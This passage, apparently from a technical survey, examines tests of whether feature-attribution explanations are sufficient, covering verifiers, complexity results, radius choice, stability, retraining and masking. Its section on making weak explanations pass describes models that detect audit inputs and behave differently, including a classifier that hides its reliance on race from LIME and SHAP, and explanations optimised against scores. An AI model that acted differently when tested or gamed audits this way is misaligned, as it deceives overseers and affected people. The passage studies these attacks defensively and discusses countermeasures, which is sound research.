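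On larger networks, timeouts can account for every feature in an explanation. De Palma and colleagues computed standard explanations for a network with 230,000 hidden neurons, using a radius of 0.25 and a limit of 60 seconds per query. For three MNIST images, the explanations averaged 452 of the 784 pixels and took about four hours each on average. The verifier did not find a flip for any of these pixels, so they were all included because of timeouts.

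They propose a definition that separates the two cases. When the verifier times out on a pixel, their method marks the pixel as unknown and lets it vary in all later queries, which gives the verifier more freedom to find flips. For the same three images, explanations grew only slightly, to 457 pixels, but the verifier found flips for 207 of them and the average time fell to 74 minutes. A reader can concentrate on those 207 pixels, but they aren't a proven explanation by themselves, because the guarantee covers them only together with the 249 unknown ones.

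Their algorithm, FaVeX, also computes each explanation faster. It tests large batches of features together until this stops making progress, reuses earlier splits, and starts each attack from the previous near miss, changing only the newly released features. On traffic signs, it was 13 times faster than the better of two earlier strategies for a network with 20 hidden neurons and 16 times faster for one with 100. On MNIST, it was about three times faster for these small networks and at most 1.8 times faster for the larger networks. On the small networks, the size of the explanations changed by less than a pixel. Faster verification changes a verdict only when a check that would have timed out now finishes.

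### Why the smallest explanation is hard to find

Checking one explanation with a verifier is already NP-hard, so every known method needs exponential time in the worst case. To find the smallest sufficient explanation, a tester has to decide whether there is a set of at most k features such that no change to the others flips the label. This requires searching over sets of features and, for each set, over changes to the other features. Bassan and colleagues prove that the combined problem is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class researchers believe is harder than NP. Even if every call to a verifier were instant, the number of sets to check could still be exponential.

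They also prove that approximation does not help in general. For networks with n features, guaranteeing an explanation within a factor of roughly √n of the smallest is just as hard. For an image of 784 pixels, √n is 28, but the theorem concerns growth as n increases and does not establish anything definite for a particular size. Heuristics may still do well on particular networks.

In practice, methods stop once no single feature can be dropped from the explanation. The result then depends on the order in which they try the features, as happens with the linear classifier at a radius of 0.8. The label cannot change there as long as the complement's weights add up to less than 3.75.

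- A method that starts with the smallest weights releases features 4, 3 and 2, for a total of 2.5. It cannot release feature 1 as well, so the explanation is feature 1 alone.
- A method that starts with the largest weight releases feature 1, for a total of 3. It then has to keep features 2 and 3 but can release feature 4, for a total of 3.5. The explanation is features 2 and 3.

Both explanations are sufficient at this radius, and removing any feature from either would make it insufficient. But one is twice as large as the other and omits the feature with the most weight.

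Some models make the search easier. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) studies neural additive models, which add up the outputs of small networks that each read only a few features. If each small network reads a single feature, the problem resembles the linear example. A verifier calculates how much each feature could lower the score within the radius, and the method releases features in order from the smallest loss, stopping before the total loss would use up the score. Refaeli and colleagues prove that the full difficulty returns once the small networks read several features each, even if that number has a fixed limit.

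Their workaround is a stricter requirement called strong sufficiency, which lets each small network use its own value for a released feature. In their example, two networks share one released feature that is either 0 or 1. Their outputs are −2 and 3 if it is 0, and 3 and −2 if it is 1, so the total is always 1 and the label never changes. Under strong sufficiency, the first network may use 0 while the second uses 1, which makes the total −4, so the explanation fails. Passing the stricter test still guarantees ordinary sufficiency, but a failure may come from a combination of values that no real input can produce.

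### How much larger explanations become

Published measurements mostly show how large an explanation must be to pass at a given radius. They are not rejection rates, because the method constructs a new explanation for each radius instead of retesting the same one. In the linear example, a method that always finds the smallest sufficient set would return no features below a radius of 0.55, one feature up to 1.2 and two up to 2.0. These explanations all pass, so their rejection rate is zero throughout, even though a fixed explanation such as feature 4 fails from 0.6 onwards.

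*Explaining, Fast and Slow* reports the following averages for MNIST.

| Radius | Pixels in the explanation | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| 0.007 | 59 | 53 s |
| 0.008 | 88 | 63 s |
| 0.009 | 119 | 82 s |
| 0.010 | 153 | 95 s |
| 0.011 | 187 | 102 s |
| 0.012 | 219 | 110 s |

If brightness runs from 0 to 1 in 256 steps, radii of 0.007 and 0.012 allow changes of about two and three steps, which nobody would notice. Yet increasing the radius from 0.007 to 0.012 raises the average explanation size from 8 to 28 per cent of the image. At 0.007, explanations average 59 pixels with a standard deviation of 96, which suggests that many contained very few pixels, or none, while others contained hundreds.

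The order in which pixels are released affects explanation size about as much as the radius does over this range. At a radius of 0.010, releasing the least sensitive pixels first gave explanations averaging 153 pixels, while going through the image in order gave 231, which is more than the average at 0.012 with the better order. Comparing explanation sizes at different radii is therefore only meaningful if the method stays the same.

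Refaeli and colleagues compared a small radius with no distance limit, using a model that predicts heart disease from 13 features. With a radius of 0.1, the average explanation under strong sufficiency contained 29 per cent of the features, or about four. When each numerical feature could take any value in the range found in the training data, the average rose to 61 per cent, or about eight, even though only five of the 13 features are numerical. The method finished for all 61 test patients in the first setting and for 60 in the second, so missing cases can hardly explain the increase. The average for one of the simpler methods they tested rose from 27 to 54 per cent, but that method finished for only 48 and 51 patients, so its two averages may describe different people.

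*Explaining, Fast and Slow* comes closest in this literature to giving a rejection rate. It ran a verifier on explanations from Anchors and SIS, two methods that look for small sufficient subsets without proving they are sufficient, for 100 images per dataset.

| Dataset | Radius | Anchors: proved sufficient | SIS: proved sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.01 | 25% | 22% |
| Traffic signs | 0.01 | 17% | 6% |
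| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.001 | 3% | 0% |

The rejection rate for Anchors on MNIST was therefore at most 75 per cent, and lower if some of the unproved explanations were timeouts. Each dataset was tested at only one radius, so the figures do not show how the rate grows with radius. They do show how much the two meanings of "budget" can differ. Anchors tests its explanations with large random changes, while the verifier checks every change within a small radius. An explanation can survive many large random changes and still fail at a radius of 0.01, because the failure can depend on a specific combination of tiny changes to hundreds of pixels, which random sampling would almost never find. The test does not determine whether such a change in prediction is a fault of the explanation or of the model.

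### Sizes counted in features

One family of tests measures the size of a perturbation by counting features, such as words or nodes. These tests start from the explanation alone and add back up to r of the features it left out. An explanation has hard stability at r if no such addition changes the label. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) introduces a weaker property, soft stability, which depends on the stability rate, the share of additions that leave the label unchanged.

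The count r limits how far an input can be from the explanation alone, whereas the sizes used so far limit how far it can be from the original input. With r = 0, the tester runs the model on the explanation alone, as Fid- does. With r equal to the size of the complement, the additions cover every subset of the complement. Even when r is small, the inputs may therefore be very far from the original input.

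The blue-and-red counting task shows how the two kinds of stability respond to r. Suppose a graph has 13 blue nodes and 10 red ones, so its label is positive, and the explanation is three of the blue nodes. The complement has ten nodes of each colour. The label changes if the added red nodes outnumber the added blue ones by at least three. The stability rates below give every permitted addition the same weight.

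| Up to r nodes added | Permitted additions | Stability rate | Hard stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 211 | 1.00 | yes |
| 3 | 1,351 | 0.91 | no |
| 4 | 6,196 | 0.95 | no |
| 5 | 21,700 | 0.88 | no |
| 6 | 60,460 | 0.91 | no |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.87 | no |

Hard stability fails at three or more added nodes. The stability rate falls, rises and falls again, because adding an even number of nodes can only produce an even difference between the colours. With four added nodes, the red ones would have to lead by four, which is rarer than a lead of three with three added nodes. A tester who required a rate of at least 0.90 would accept the explanation at r = 3, 4 and 6 but reject it at 5 and 20.

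The stability rate is much easier to establish than hard stability. Jin and colleagues propose an algorithm that works for any model and any attribution method and needs relatively few samples. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 740 random additions are enough to estimate a rate to within 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence, however many features the input has. Because the rate is an average, a value near 1 does not rule out rare flips.

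Earlier guarantees of hard stability, by contrast, rely on heavily smoothed classifiers and, according to Jin and colleagues, are often conservative. A smoothed classifier averages the model's outputs over many copies of the input, each of which keeps every feature only with some probability λ. A short calculation shows why the smoothing has to be heavy:

1. Adding one feature to the input affects only the copies that keep it, which are a share λ of the total, so no class probability can move by more than λ.
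2. Adding r features can lower the leading class by at most rλ and raise the runner-up by at most rλ.
3. The label is therefore safe as long as 2rλ is smaller than the gap between the two classes.

With a gap of 0.6, the guarantee covers two added features if each copy keeps one feature in eight, and none if each copy keeps half. Even with the largest possible gap, keeping one feature in eight extends the guarantee to at most three added features, and the model has to classify inputs that have lost seven eighths of their content. Jin and colleagues find that mild smoothing gives a better balance between accuracy and stability when the aim is soft stability. Either way, the verdict applies to the smoothed classifier, so an auditor has to check that this is the classifier in use.

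### Choosing a radius

Many studies choose the radius by convention. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* used 0.01 for MNIST and traffic signs because that value is common in an annual competition for verifiers. For the photographs it used 0.001, because that network was not very robust. Using a smaller radius is a sensible way to get informative explanations from a fragile network, but an audit that followed this rule would give the most fragile models the easiest test. De Palma and colleagues used a radius of 0.25 for MNIST, 25 times the conventional one. Their larger networks had been trained to withstand changes of up to 0.2.

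A defensible radius has to be larger than the critical radius of the empty explanation, or every explanation passes. This lower limit varies by input, and a tester can estimate it by running the same test with no features held fixed. Increasing the radius beyond the range of possible feature values does not change the test, provided that the tester excludes impossible values such as negative brightness.

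Between these limits, the right radius depends on what the explanation is supposed to guarantee. Refaeli and colleagues rescaled each numerical feature by its standard deviation, so their radius of 0.1 means a tenth of a standard deviation. If blood pressure has a standard deviation of 18 points, the test allows a change of 1.8 points. Two readings from the same person often differ by more than that. This radius suits a doctor who wants to know whether small errors in the features outside the explanation could have changed the prediction, and larger errors would call for a larger radius. A doctor who wants to know whether the prediction would hold for any patient with the same values for the features in the explanation needs a test that lets the other features vary over their whole range. The first doctor would receive an explanation of about four features and the second one of about eight,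 and both explanations would be correct.

An auditor who cannot justify one radius can report each explanation's critical radius instead. A verifier can narrow it down by repeated halving. If the possible range is 0 to 1, the first query tests a radius of 0.5, the second tests 0.25 or 0.75 depending on the answer, and ten decisive answers locate the critical radius to within 0.001. If the verifier times out, it leaves a wider interval, from the largest radius proved safe to the smallest radius at which a flip is known. Plotting these intervals for all the explanations gives upper and lower limits on the rejection rate at every radius, so readers can apply the radius that suits their purpose.

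## How weak explanations are made to pass

The radius is only one of the settings that someone can choose to favour an explanation. A company that audits its own model chooses the entire test. If an outside auditor runs the test, the company still supplies the explanations and can adjust them until they score well. It can also train the model to respond differently to an auditor's inputs than to customers' inputs. Each of these practices can cause false acceptances.

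### Choosing a test that misses the omission

A tester who knows which feature the model relies on can choose perturbations that leave that feature unchanged. If the model counts nodes, for example, the tester can remove only edges and then truthfully report that no predictions changed across fifty perturbed inputs per explanation.

Published validation of a sufficiency test may not reveal that it passes weak explanations. Azzolin and colleagues point out that some earlier researchers validated such tests by comparing the scores with explanations they considered correct, while others randomised explanations step by step and checked whether the scores worsened accordingly. Neither method shows whether a test rejects an explanation that is certainly false.

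An auditor can run tests from several families and reject any explanation that fails at least one of them. The share that such a battery rejects cannot exceed the sum of the individual rejection rates, so the rates that Azzolin and colleagues measured limit how much it can help. On SMGNN's false explanations for counting, Fid-, RFid- and Suf rejected 12, 0 and 0 per cent, so all three together would reject only 12 per cent. For sentiment, the limit is 26 per cent (8 + 4 + 14). EST alone rejected 48 per cent for counting and 54 per cent for sentiment. For molecules, Suf alone rejected 99 per cent, so a battery that included it would reject at least as many. More families help only if one of them changes what the model uses. The battery also rejects every adequate explanation that any of its tests rejects. With Suf included, it would reject at least 76 per cent of SMGNN's adequate explanations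 for counting.

### Optimising the explanation against the score

A company that cannot choose the test can still optimize its explanations for the score. In the film review, "great" and "lovely" together have a better deletion score than the whole review, so a method that searches for the best score will omit "thin", even though the classifier uses that word.

Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, measured what such a search can achieve, using a sentiment classifier on film-review sentences that averaged 19 words. They combined sufficiency with another ERASER score, comprehensiveness, which is the fall in probability when the tester deletes the explanation. Higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency are better, so they searched for the ranking of words that gave the largest value of comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, with both scores averaged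 over explanations of every length.

A 19-word sentence has too many possible rankings to try them all, so they used beam search. It tries each word in first place, keeps the 100 best partial rankings, extends each by one word, and repeats until it has ranked every word. The table compares the result with random rankings and with two existing methods, a gradient method and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs on perturbed copies of the input.

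| Ranking | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.218 | 0.212 | 0.006 |
| Gradient | 0.327 | 0.108 | 0.218 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 0.649 |
| Beam search | 0.740 | 0.020 | 0.720 |

Optimising against the score takes little time. The search took 4.4 seconds per sentence, slightly less than LIME. A version that kept only one partial ranking took 0.4 seconds and still beat LIME, with a difference of 0.697.

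Optimising the rankings didn't obviously make the explanations worse. Zhou and Shah found that the optimised rankings did about as well on other scores as the best existing methods. Deleting words in the order of the optimised ranking flipped the label after 25 per cent of the words on average, compared with 28 per cent for LIME. They also shuffled the rankings slightly. If the search had exploited quirks of particular sentence fragments, its scores should have fallen sharply, but they fell only a little faster than those of other methods.

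In another experiment, Zhou and Shah gave sentences random labels, altered the text to match the labels, and retrained the classifier, so that they knew which words it had to use. When they added one word to each sentence to indicate its label, the search always ranked that word first. When they instead swapped common words and punctuation marks throughout the sentence, the search put only 60 per cent of the relevant words at the top of its ranking, or 54 per cent if they altered just one of the two classes. SHAP, another method based on perturbations, put 65 and 62 per cent there. Some of the shortfall may be harmless, since a classifier may not need every relevant word when there are several. But SHAP still found more of them than the search, which optimised for sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

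A second way to optimise against a test that samples perturbations is to keep submitting explanations until one passes. If each sampled perturbation has a 5 per cent chance of flipping the prediction, an explanation has an 8 per cent chance of surviving fifty of them. A company that privately tests thirty such explanations, each on its own fifty perturbations, has a 91 per cent chance of finding at least one that passes. If the auditor then reuses the same perturbed inputs, that explanation is certain to pass again.

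The auditor can fix this by drawing new perturbations after the company has submitted its explanations, which brings the chance of passing back down to 8 per cent. This removes the benefit of luck, but it doesn't help against an explanation that the perturbation family rarely exposes, such as the violet node in a lopsided graph. The auditor can also keep the family secret, but only a handful are in common use, so a company can prepare for all of them.

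An auditor can also search for flips as deliberately as the company searched for the explanation. But if the company ran the same search before submitting, it will have discarded every explanation for which it found a flip, so the auditor's search has to be longer or different.

### Models that recognise test inputs

A film review reduced to one word does not look like anything a customer would submit. A model that can distinguish such fragments from ordinary reviews can treat them differently, in which case the test measures behaviour that customers don't encounter.

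Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, raised explanation scores without changing any prediction or explanation on ordinary texts. They gave a text classifier a detector that judges whether an input is an ordinary text, an explanation on its own, or a text without its explanation. Ordinary texts go to the original classifier. For an explanation on its own, the system reports the expected label with probability 1, and for a text without its explanation, it reports that label with probability 0.

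In the film review, "cast" originally had a poor deletion score of 0.23. If a detector recognises "cast" as an explanation for a positive review, the score becomes 0.73 − 1 = −0.27, which is better than any explanation of that review can score without a detector.

The experiment used film reviews and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. Each explanation was the 10 per cent of words that a method ranked highest. The table shows scores before and after adding the detector. As before, the signs are set so that low sufficiency is good.

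| Explanation method | Reviews: comprehensiveness | Reviews: sufficiency | BoolQ: comprehensiveness | BoolQ: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 → 0.89 | 0.11 → 0.09 | 0.05 → 0.59 | 0.01 → −0.16 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 → 0.83 | 0.08 → 0.09 | 0.03 → 0.73 | 0.00 → −0.25 |
| LIME | 0.38 → 0.82 | 0.01 → 0.00 | 0.09 → 0.73 | −0.08 → −0.26 |

Comprehensiveness rose sharply everywhere, but sufficiency on the film reviews hardly moved. It had little room to improve, because the original classifier already gave its label an average probability of 86 per cent from the explanation alone. A flawless detector would have brought every sufficiency score to zero or below, so this one must have misclassified some of the explanations behind the two scores of 0.09.

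Hsia and colleagues also report that randomly chosen words scored better with the detector than any real method did without it. Their figures for random words are identical on both datasets, which looks like a copying error, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

Detecting perturbed inputs can also hide what a model relies on. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built a classifier designed to use only race to label criminal defendants as likely or unlikely to reoffend. They used COMPAS, a dataset of 6,172 defendants in Florida. When a detector judged that an input was a perturbed copy, the classifier switched to an invented feature unrelated to race. LIME then ranked the invented feature first for every defendant in the test set, and SHAP stopped ranking race first for 84 per cent of them. On real records, the version built against LIME always gave the same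 label as a classifier that used only race, and the version built against SHAP did so 91 per cent of the time.

Slack and colleagues did not run a sufficiency test, but the result is easy to work out if the detector is flawless. The tester keeps the invented feature, which is the false explanation, fixed and changes everything else, so the classifier gives the label that belongs to that feature on every try. Because the feature is unrelated to race, this label matches the original one for about half of the defendants. The false explanation passes for those defendants however many tries the tester makes, and it fails on the first try for the rest.

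Extra tries become useful again if the detector makes mistakes. Suppose it misses one perturbed input in twenty, independently on each try, and half of the perturbations change race to a value with the opposite label. Each try then has a 2.5 per cent chance of flipping the label. For the defendants whose false explanations used to pass, the chance of a rejection is 72 per cent after fifty tries and 99 per cent after two hundred. The label would still stay the same on 97.5 per cent of tries on average, so an averaging rule is much easier to deceive with an imperfect detector than the worst-case rule.

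The experiments on COMPAS suggest how well a detector must tell perturbed inputs from real ones to deceive methods that combine many perturbed inputs. When Slack and colleagues varied the detector's F1 score, LIME became very vulnerable above about 0.8. The attack began to affect SHAP at about 0.45, but the effect was gradual, and hiding race completely required a very accurate detector. When the detector could not tell perturbed inputs from real ones, both methods again identified race as the most important feature.

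An auditor can therefore defend against detectors by making perturbed inputs more realistic, for example by filling gaps with text from real documents. It may also help to use a perturbation family the company doesn't expect, since classifiers built to deceive LIME did not deceive SHAP. But classifiers built to deceive SHAP had mixed success against LIME, so a company may not need to know exactly which perturbations the auditor will use. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against this attack.

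### Auditing with real inputs

Inputs that customers actually submit are the most realistic, and a model cannot identify them as tests. But an auditor who uses only these inputs may need an enormous number of them, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg calculate how many.

The auditor receives n inputs drawn at random from ordinary use, with the model's label and the company's explanation for each, but cannot choose inputs or run the model. Each explanation consists of a region around the input and a simple rule for labeling the inputs in that region. For Anchors, the region contains the inputs that share the listed features, and the rule gives them all the same label.

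The local loss of an explanation is the share of real inputs in its region that the model and the rule label differently. For Anchors, this is the flip probability p from earlier, with the perturbed inputs drawn from ordinary use. The auditor sets a threshold γ and has to estimate the share of explanations with a local loss of at least γ.

The difficulty depends on the locality λ, which is the chance that a random real input falls inside the smallest region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that for every auditing procedure there is a model and a set of explanations for which the estimate is wrong at least a third of the time if

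n ≤ c₀ / (ε × λ^(1 − c₁ε))

Here ε is the larger of the auditor's two error tolerances, and c₀ and c₁ are constants. When ε is small, the data required grows almost in proportion to 1/λ, so regions a tenth of the size require nearly ten times as much.

An auditor learns very little about a region from a single input in it. The proof constructs models for which the auditor learns nothing about a region until roughly 1/ε inputs have landed inside. If only one real input in a million falls in the region, the auditor has to collect about 50 million inputs to see fifty there. An auditor who could choose the inputs would need to run the model only fifty times. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also describe a procedure that succeeds with an amount of data proportional to 1/λ, which confirms that the size of the regions is the main obstacle.

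The guaranteed minimum is much lower than 50 million. With a tolerance of 0.01, the proof's constants rule out success with up to about 130 inputs if λ is one in a million, and up to about 42 million if λ is one in a trillion. The theorem is therefore a serious obstacle only for extremely small regions.

A local explanation can cover a tiny share of the data. In an example by Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, the data lie on three nested spheres and each explanation is a linear rule inside a ball. For an input on the outer sphere, the explanation either has a local loss of at least 1/6 or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the data, where d is the number of features. With 30 features, that is about one input in 69 trillion. The example is artificial, and nobody has measured this share for common methods on real images. But an explanation that highlights individual pixels would rarely apply to another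 image, so a tiny share is plausible.

A company can also make its regions small on purpose. If a region contains only the original input, the local loss is zero but the explanation is worthless. An auditor should therefore check how much of the data each explanation covers, and should not count a low loss on a tiny region as evidence.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that outside users cannot verify such explanations and that auditors need more access to the model. The least demanding form of access lets auditors run the model on inputs they choose. This removes the shortage of data, because they can create as many inputs in a region as they need, but these inputs are artificial and a detector may recognise them.

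An auditor with access to the program and its parameters could see a separate detector like the one Hsia and colleagues added, and could use a verifier to check every input within a radius. A detector built into the same network as the classifier would be much harder to find. Companies are likely to resist giving this much access, since the model may be valuable intellectual property.

### Evaluators trained on masked inputs

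Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, avoid running the suspect model on fragments by training a separate model, EVAL-X, to predict labels from incomplete inputs. During training, each feature has a 50% chance of being hidden, so EVAL-X learns what any subset of features reveals about the label. The tester then gives EVAL-X only the explanation. If EVAL-X is much less accurate than the original model, the explanation probably contains a signal that only the original model can use.

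EVAL-X is designed for models that learn to select features and to classify the selection at the same time. One of these, L2X, classified handwritten digits with 96 per cent accuracy from a single selected pixel per image. The pixel's value carries almost no information about the digit, but L2X could use the pixel's position as a code for it. EVAL-X has not learned this code because it was trained on images with features hidden at random.

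Such a code can also conceal a single important feature. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting whether a patient with chest pain will die. If troponin, a blood marker of heart damage, is high, doctors should look at a heart scan, and if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. A model can highlight only the heart scan, and its classifier can infer from this choice that troponin was high. The explanation then omits troponin, although every prediction depends on it. Jethani and colleagues prove that when a task branches in this way, training that penalises large explanations favours leaving out the feature that determines the branch.

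*Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) defines this extra information using conditional dependence. An explanation encodes the label if knowing which features were selected gives information about the label beyond what the values of those features give. In the counting task, the model's choice of the violet node is informative about the label, although the node itself is not.

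EVAL-X can also pass weak explanations. Hsia and colleagues built explanations for a classifier's predictions on film reviews without examining how it had reached them. For each review, they picked the words most characteristic of the predicted label in the training data. The classifier was 92.5 per cent accurate. EVAL-X's accuracy was 62 per cent with one such word, 78 per cent with five, 84 per cent with ten and 92 per cent with a hundred. Hsia and colleagues counted a drop of more than ten points from the classifier's accuracy as detection, so explanations of ten words or more passed. The ten-word result was close to the cutoff and varied by about five points between runs, but the longer explanations passed comfortably.

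Someone with access to EVAL-X can make a weak explanation pass with a single word, by finding a word in the review that makes EVAL-X predict the desired label. Keeping EVAL-X secret makes this harder but doesn't prevent it. Hsia and colleagues trained four substitutes for EVAL-X on the same data and chose words by majority vote among them. The resulting explanations passed on both of the study's accuracy measures once they contained at least 50 words.

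In one sense these explanations deserve to pass EVAL-X, since the selected words do indicate whether a review is positive. But EVAL-X measures how well the words predict the label, not whether the classifier used them. Two classifiers that reach the same label in different ways would receive the same explanation and score. To find out which words a particular classifier relies on, the auditor still has to run that classifier on changed inputs.

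## How adequate explanations come to fail

Running the suspect classifier on changed inputs can also cause the opposite error, rejecting an adequate explanation. The changed input may resemble nothing in the training data, so the model's output on it means little. The model may also be so fragile that a tiny, well-chosen change to the complement flips the label. Or an attacker may have tampered with the input beforehand, so that a usually reliable explanation method selects the wrong features.

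### Inputs unlike the training data

In *Robust Infidelity*, Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023) give a sentiment classifier a fragment of a film review, "The beautiful images and solemn words", which it labels "positive" with a probability of 99 per cent. They then delete the words one by one, in order of importance. When only "words" is left, the probability is still 95 per cent, although that word gives no information about the film. A deletion test would therefore pass "words" as an explanation. If the classifier also tends to label other short fragments "positive", the same test could fail an adequate explanation of a negative review.

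Crothers and colleagues also examined the vectors that two text classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa, compute for whole texts. They masked words until the number of masks equalled half the average text length. The average vector moved by a cosine distance of 0.12 to 0.46, depending on the model and dataset. A distance of 0 means no change of direction, and 1 means an unrelated direction. In short reviews, which averaged 12 tokens, masking just two important tokens moved the vectors away from those of ordinary reviews.

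Unusual vectors don't prove that the predictions are wrong, but Amara, El-Assady and Ying (2023) offer more direct evidence in *GInX-Eval*. They used an artificial dataset in which each graph contains either a house-shaped or a grid-shaped motif, and the label says which. The motif makes up about 6.5 per cent of the edges. In one experiment they removed edges outside the motif first, which amounts to a sufficiency test of an explanation that contains everything bearing on the label. The model's accuracy fell, even though the motif remains intact with 90 per cent of the edges gone. It did not fall when they fine-tuned the model (trained it a little further) on graphs reduced in this way.

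The motif clearly contained enough information to determine the label, although the original model may have relied partly on the surrounding edges, and fine-tuning may have removed that reliance. On four of the five datasets with known explanations, those explanations scored only about 0.5 out of a perfect 1 on a sufficiency measure. On graphs made from handwritten digits, an explanation that deliberately ranked the edges in reverse order of importance scored best.

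### Retraining, and what it leaks

If the problem is that the model has never seen masked inputs, one remedy is to train it on some. RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), which Hooker and colleagues introduced for images in 2019, removes the pixels an explanation method ranks highest from every training and test image, then trains and tests a new model on the altered images. A large drop in accuracy suggests that the removed pixels were informative. To study sufficiency, a tester would remove the lowest-ranked pixels instead and look for a small drop.

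However, the new model can learn from the shape of the gap. If a method highlights the strokes of a handwritten 7, removing them leaves a hole in the shape of a 7. Rong and colleagues identified this leak in 2022. They proposed filling the hole with noisy interpolation from neighbouring pixels, which makes it harder to detect.

The leak is especially damaging for sufficiency tests because it means retraining can replace false rejections with false acceptances. In the counting task, a model retrained on the green and violet nodes alone would learn which label each colour stands for and reach perfect accuracy, so the worthless explanations would pass.

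GInX-Eval applies the idea to graphs, fine-tuning an existing model instead of training a new one. Amara and colleagues removed between 10 and 90 per cent of the edges, starting with those each method ranked highest. Removing random edges reduced accuracy more than removing the edges chosen by five of the methods, including Grad-CAM and integrated gradients, both standard gradient-based methods. This reversed the ranking from the usual sufficiency score, which had placed gradient-based methods above several other methods.

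The test result also depends on how the tester removes an edge. When Amara and colleagues set an edge's weight to zero but left it in the graph's list of connections, accuracy fell only about a tenth as much as when they removed the edge completely. They suggest that the fine-tuned model could still use the masked edges.

Fine-tuning takes a lot of compute, since testing twelve methods at nine levels of removal requires 108 fine-tuned models for each dataset and architecture. Amara and colleagues recommend GInX-Eval for validating other tests, not for routine use. GInX-Eval also measures what a fine-tuned model can learn from the remaining edges, which may differ from what the original model used.

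### Random masks and a cap on removal

*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2025) avoids the leak by fine-tuning one model on inputs with randomly masked features. Because the masks don't depend on any explanation, their shape carries no information about the label, and the same model can be used for every explanation method.

They also limit how much the test removes. Let n be the number of features in the input, s the number in the explanation, and β the largest share of the input that the random masks covered during fine-tuning. If the tester asks to remove a share α of the complement, F-Fidelity uses

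α′ = min(α, βn / (n − s))

For an image with 784 pixels and an explanation containing 84 of them, removing 90 per cent of the other pixels would remove 630. With β = 0.1, F-Fidelity removes at most 78, so the perturbed images resemble those used in fine-tuning.

To validate F-Fidelity, Zheng and colleagues took explanations from established methods and added increasing amounts of noise to them, which gave a known ranking from least to most noisy. They measured how closely each test's scores reproduced this ranking, using a correlation where 1 is perfect. When they removed the least important features first, the order that corresponds to sufficiency, all the tests scored 1.00 on both image datasets, so F-Fidelity had no advantage. On sensor readings from boilers, the deletion score reached 0.22, ROAR 0.36, an earlier test with random removal 0.53 and F-Fidelity 0.86.

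On text, the plain deletion score already ranked the explanations almost perfectly. Zheng and colleagues conclude that text models are often robust to missing words and that simpler tests are preferable for text. This need not contradict Crothers and colleagues, who measured something different. Zheng and colleagues ranked explanations of one model by their average scores over many texts. Such a ranking can be correct even if the model behaves strangely on individual fragments, because the strange outputs affect all the explanations. Likewise, a perfect correlation doesn't imply a low false rejection rate, since a test that wrongly failed half the explanations in every group could still put the groups in the right order.

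Lowering the cap to prevent false rejections also hides some omissions. In the graph with 12 red nodes, 8 blue ones, a green one and a violet one, a β of 0.1 lets the tester remove only two nodes. Blue would outnumber red only if the tester removed at least five red nodes, so the green node always passes.

### Adversarial values as replacements

Instead of limiting how much they remove, Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026), in *AIM*, change what they put in its place. Their method, Adversarial Information Masking, first attacks the whole input, nudging every feature in the direction that makes the model's prediction worse. This produces an adversarial copy x_adv. The tester then copies the values of selected features from it:

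x′ = (1 − M) ⊙ x + M ⊙ x_adv

Here M is 1 for the features to replace and 0 for the rest. The attack is just strong enough to reduce the model's accuracy to about chance when M is 1 for the whole input. The replaced features lose their useful information without becoming black patches or stretches of silence.

Hsieh and colleagues compared AIM with zeros and with interpolation on images, audio and brain recordings (EEG). As a check, they ranked the features at random. Masking the top of a random ranking should reduce accuracy as much as masking the bottom, so any gap between the two comes from the test itself. On a scale where 1 is the accuracy lost when everything is masked, the gap for EEG time windows was 0.126 with zeros, 0.006 with interpolation and 0.003 with AIM. For audio spectrograms, the gap was largest with interpolation, at 0.088, and was 0.001 with AIM.

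They also ranked the explanation methods twice, once by masking the most important features first and once by masking the least important first. Across 48 combinations of dataset, model and feature type, the two rankings agreed most with AIM in 30, with interpolation in 10 and with zeros in 8. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the rankings agreed more with interpolation than with AIM for all three models. With zeros, the two ImageNet rankings were negatively correlated, with correlations between −0.31 and −0.62.

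None of these comparisons used explanations known to be adequate, so they do not show how often AIM would wrongly reject one. AIM also makes a flipped label harder to interpret. Its replacement values are designed to push the prediction towards a wrong label, so a flip could mean either that the explanation omitted something or that the model is easy to push.

### When the model is fragile

A small example shows why researchers disagree about such flips. A classifier of black-and-white images multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight, adds up the results, subtracts 2, and outputs "yes" if the score is above 0. In one image, ten bright pixels, each with brightness 1 and weight 0.5, contribute 5 points. The other 700 pixels each have a weight of −0.1 but are black (brightness 0), so they contribute nothing. The score is therefore 3, and the explanation consists of the ten bright pixels.

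This explanation accounts for every point in the score, and deleting the black pixels by setting them to 0 changes nothing. But if the tester raises all 700 of them by 0.05, a barely visible change, the score falls by 3.5 and the label flips.

On the formal view, the explanation is insufficient by definition, so rejecting it is correct. The claim was that the ten pixels guarantee the label within a distance of 0.05, and a counterexample exists. The model also uses the other pixels, since together they can outweigh the ten. *Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire* (Li, Geisler and colleagues, 2024) describes a graph metric called OAR that follows this view. OAR scores an explanation higher when it is harder to reverse the prediction by changing the rest of the graph. It also gives less weight to perturbed graphs that look unlike the original data, which addresses the separate problem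 of unusual inputs.

On the other view, the test has measured the model's robustness. If the 700 weights were −0.01 instead of −0.1, the same change would lower the score by only 0.35. The ten pixels would still contribute 5 points, and the explanation would pass. The verdicts differ even though the two models gave this image the same label for the same reason.

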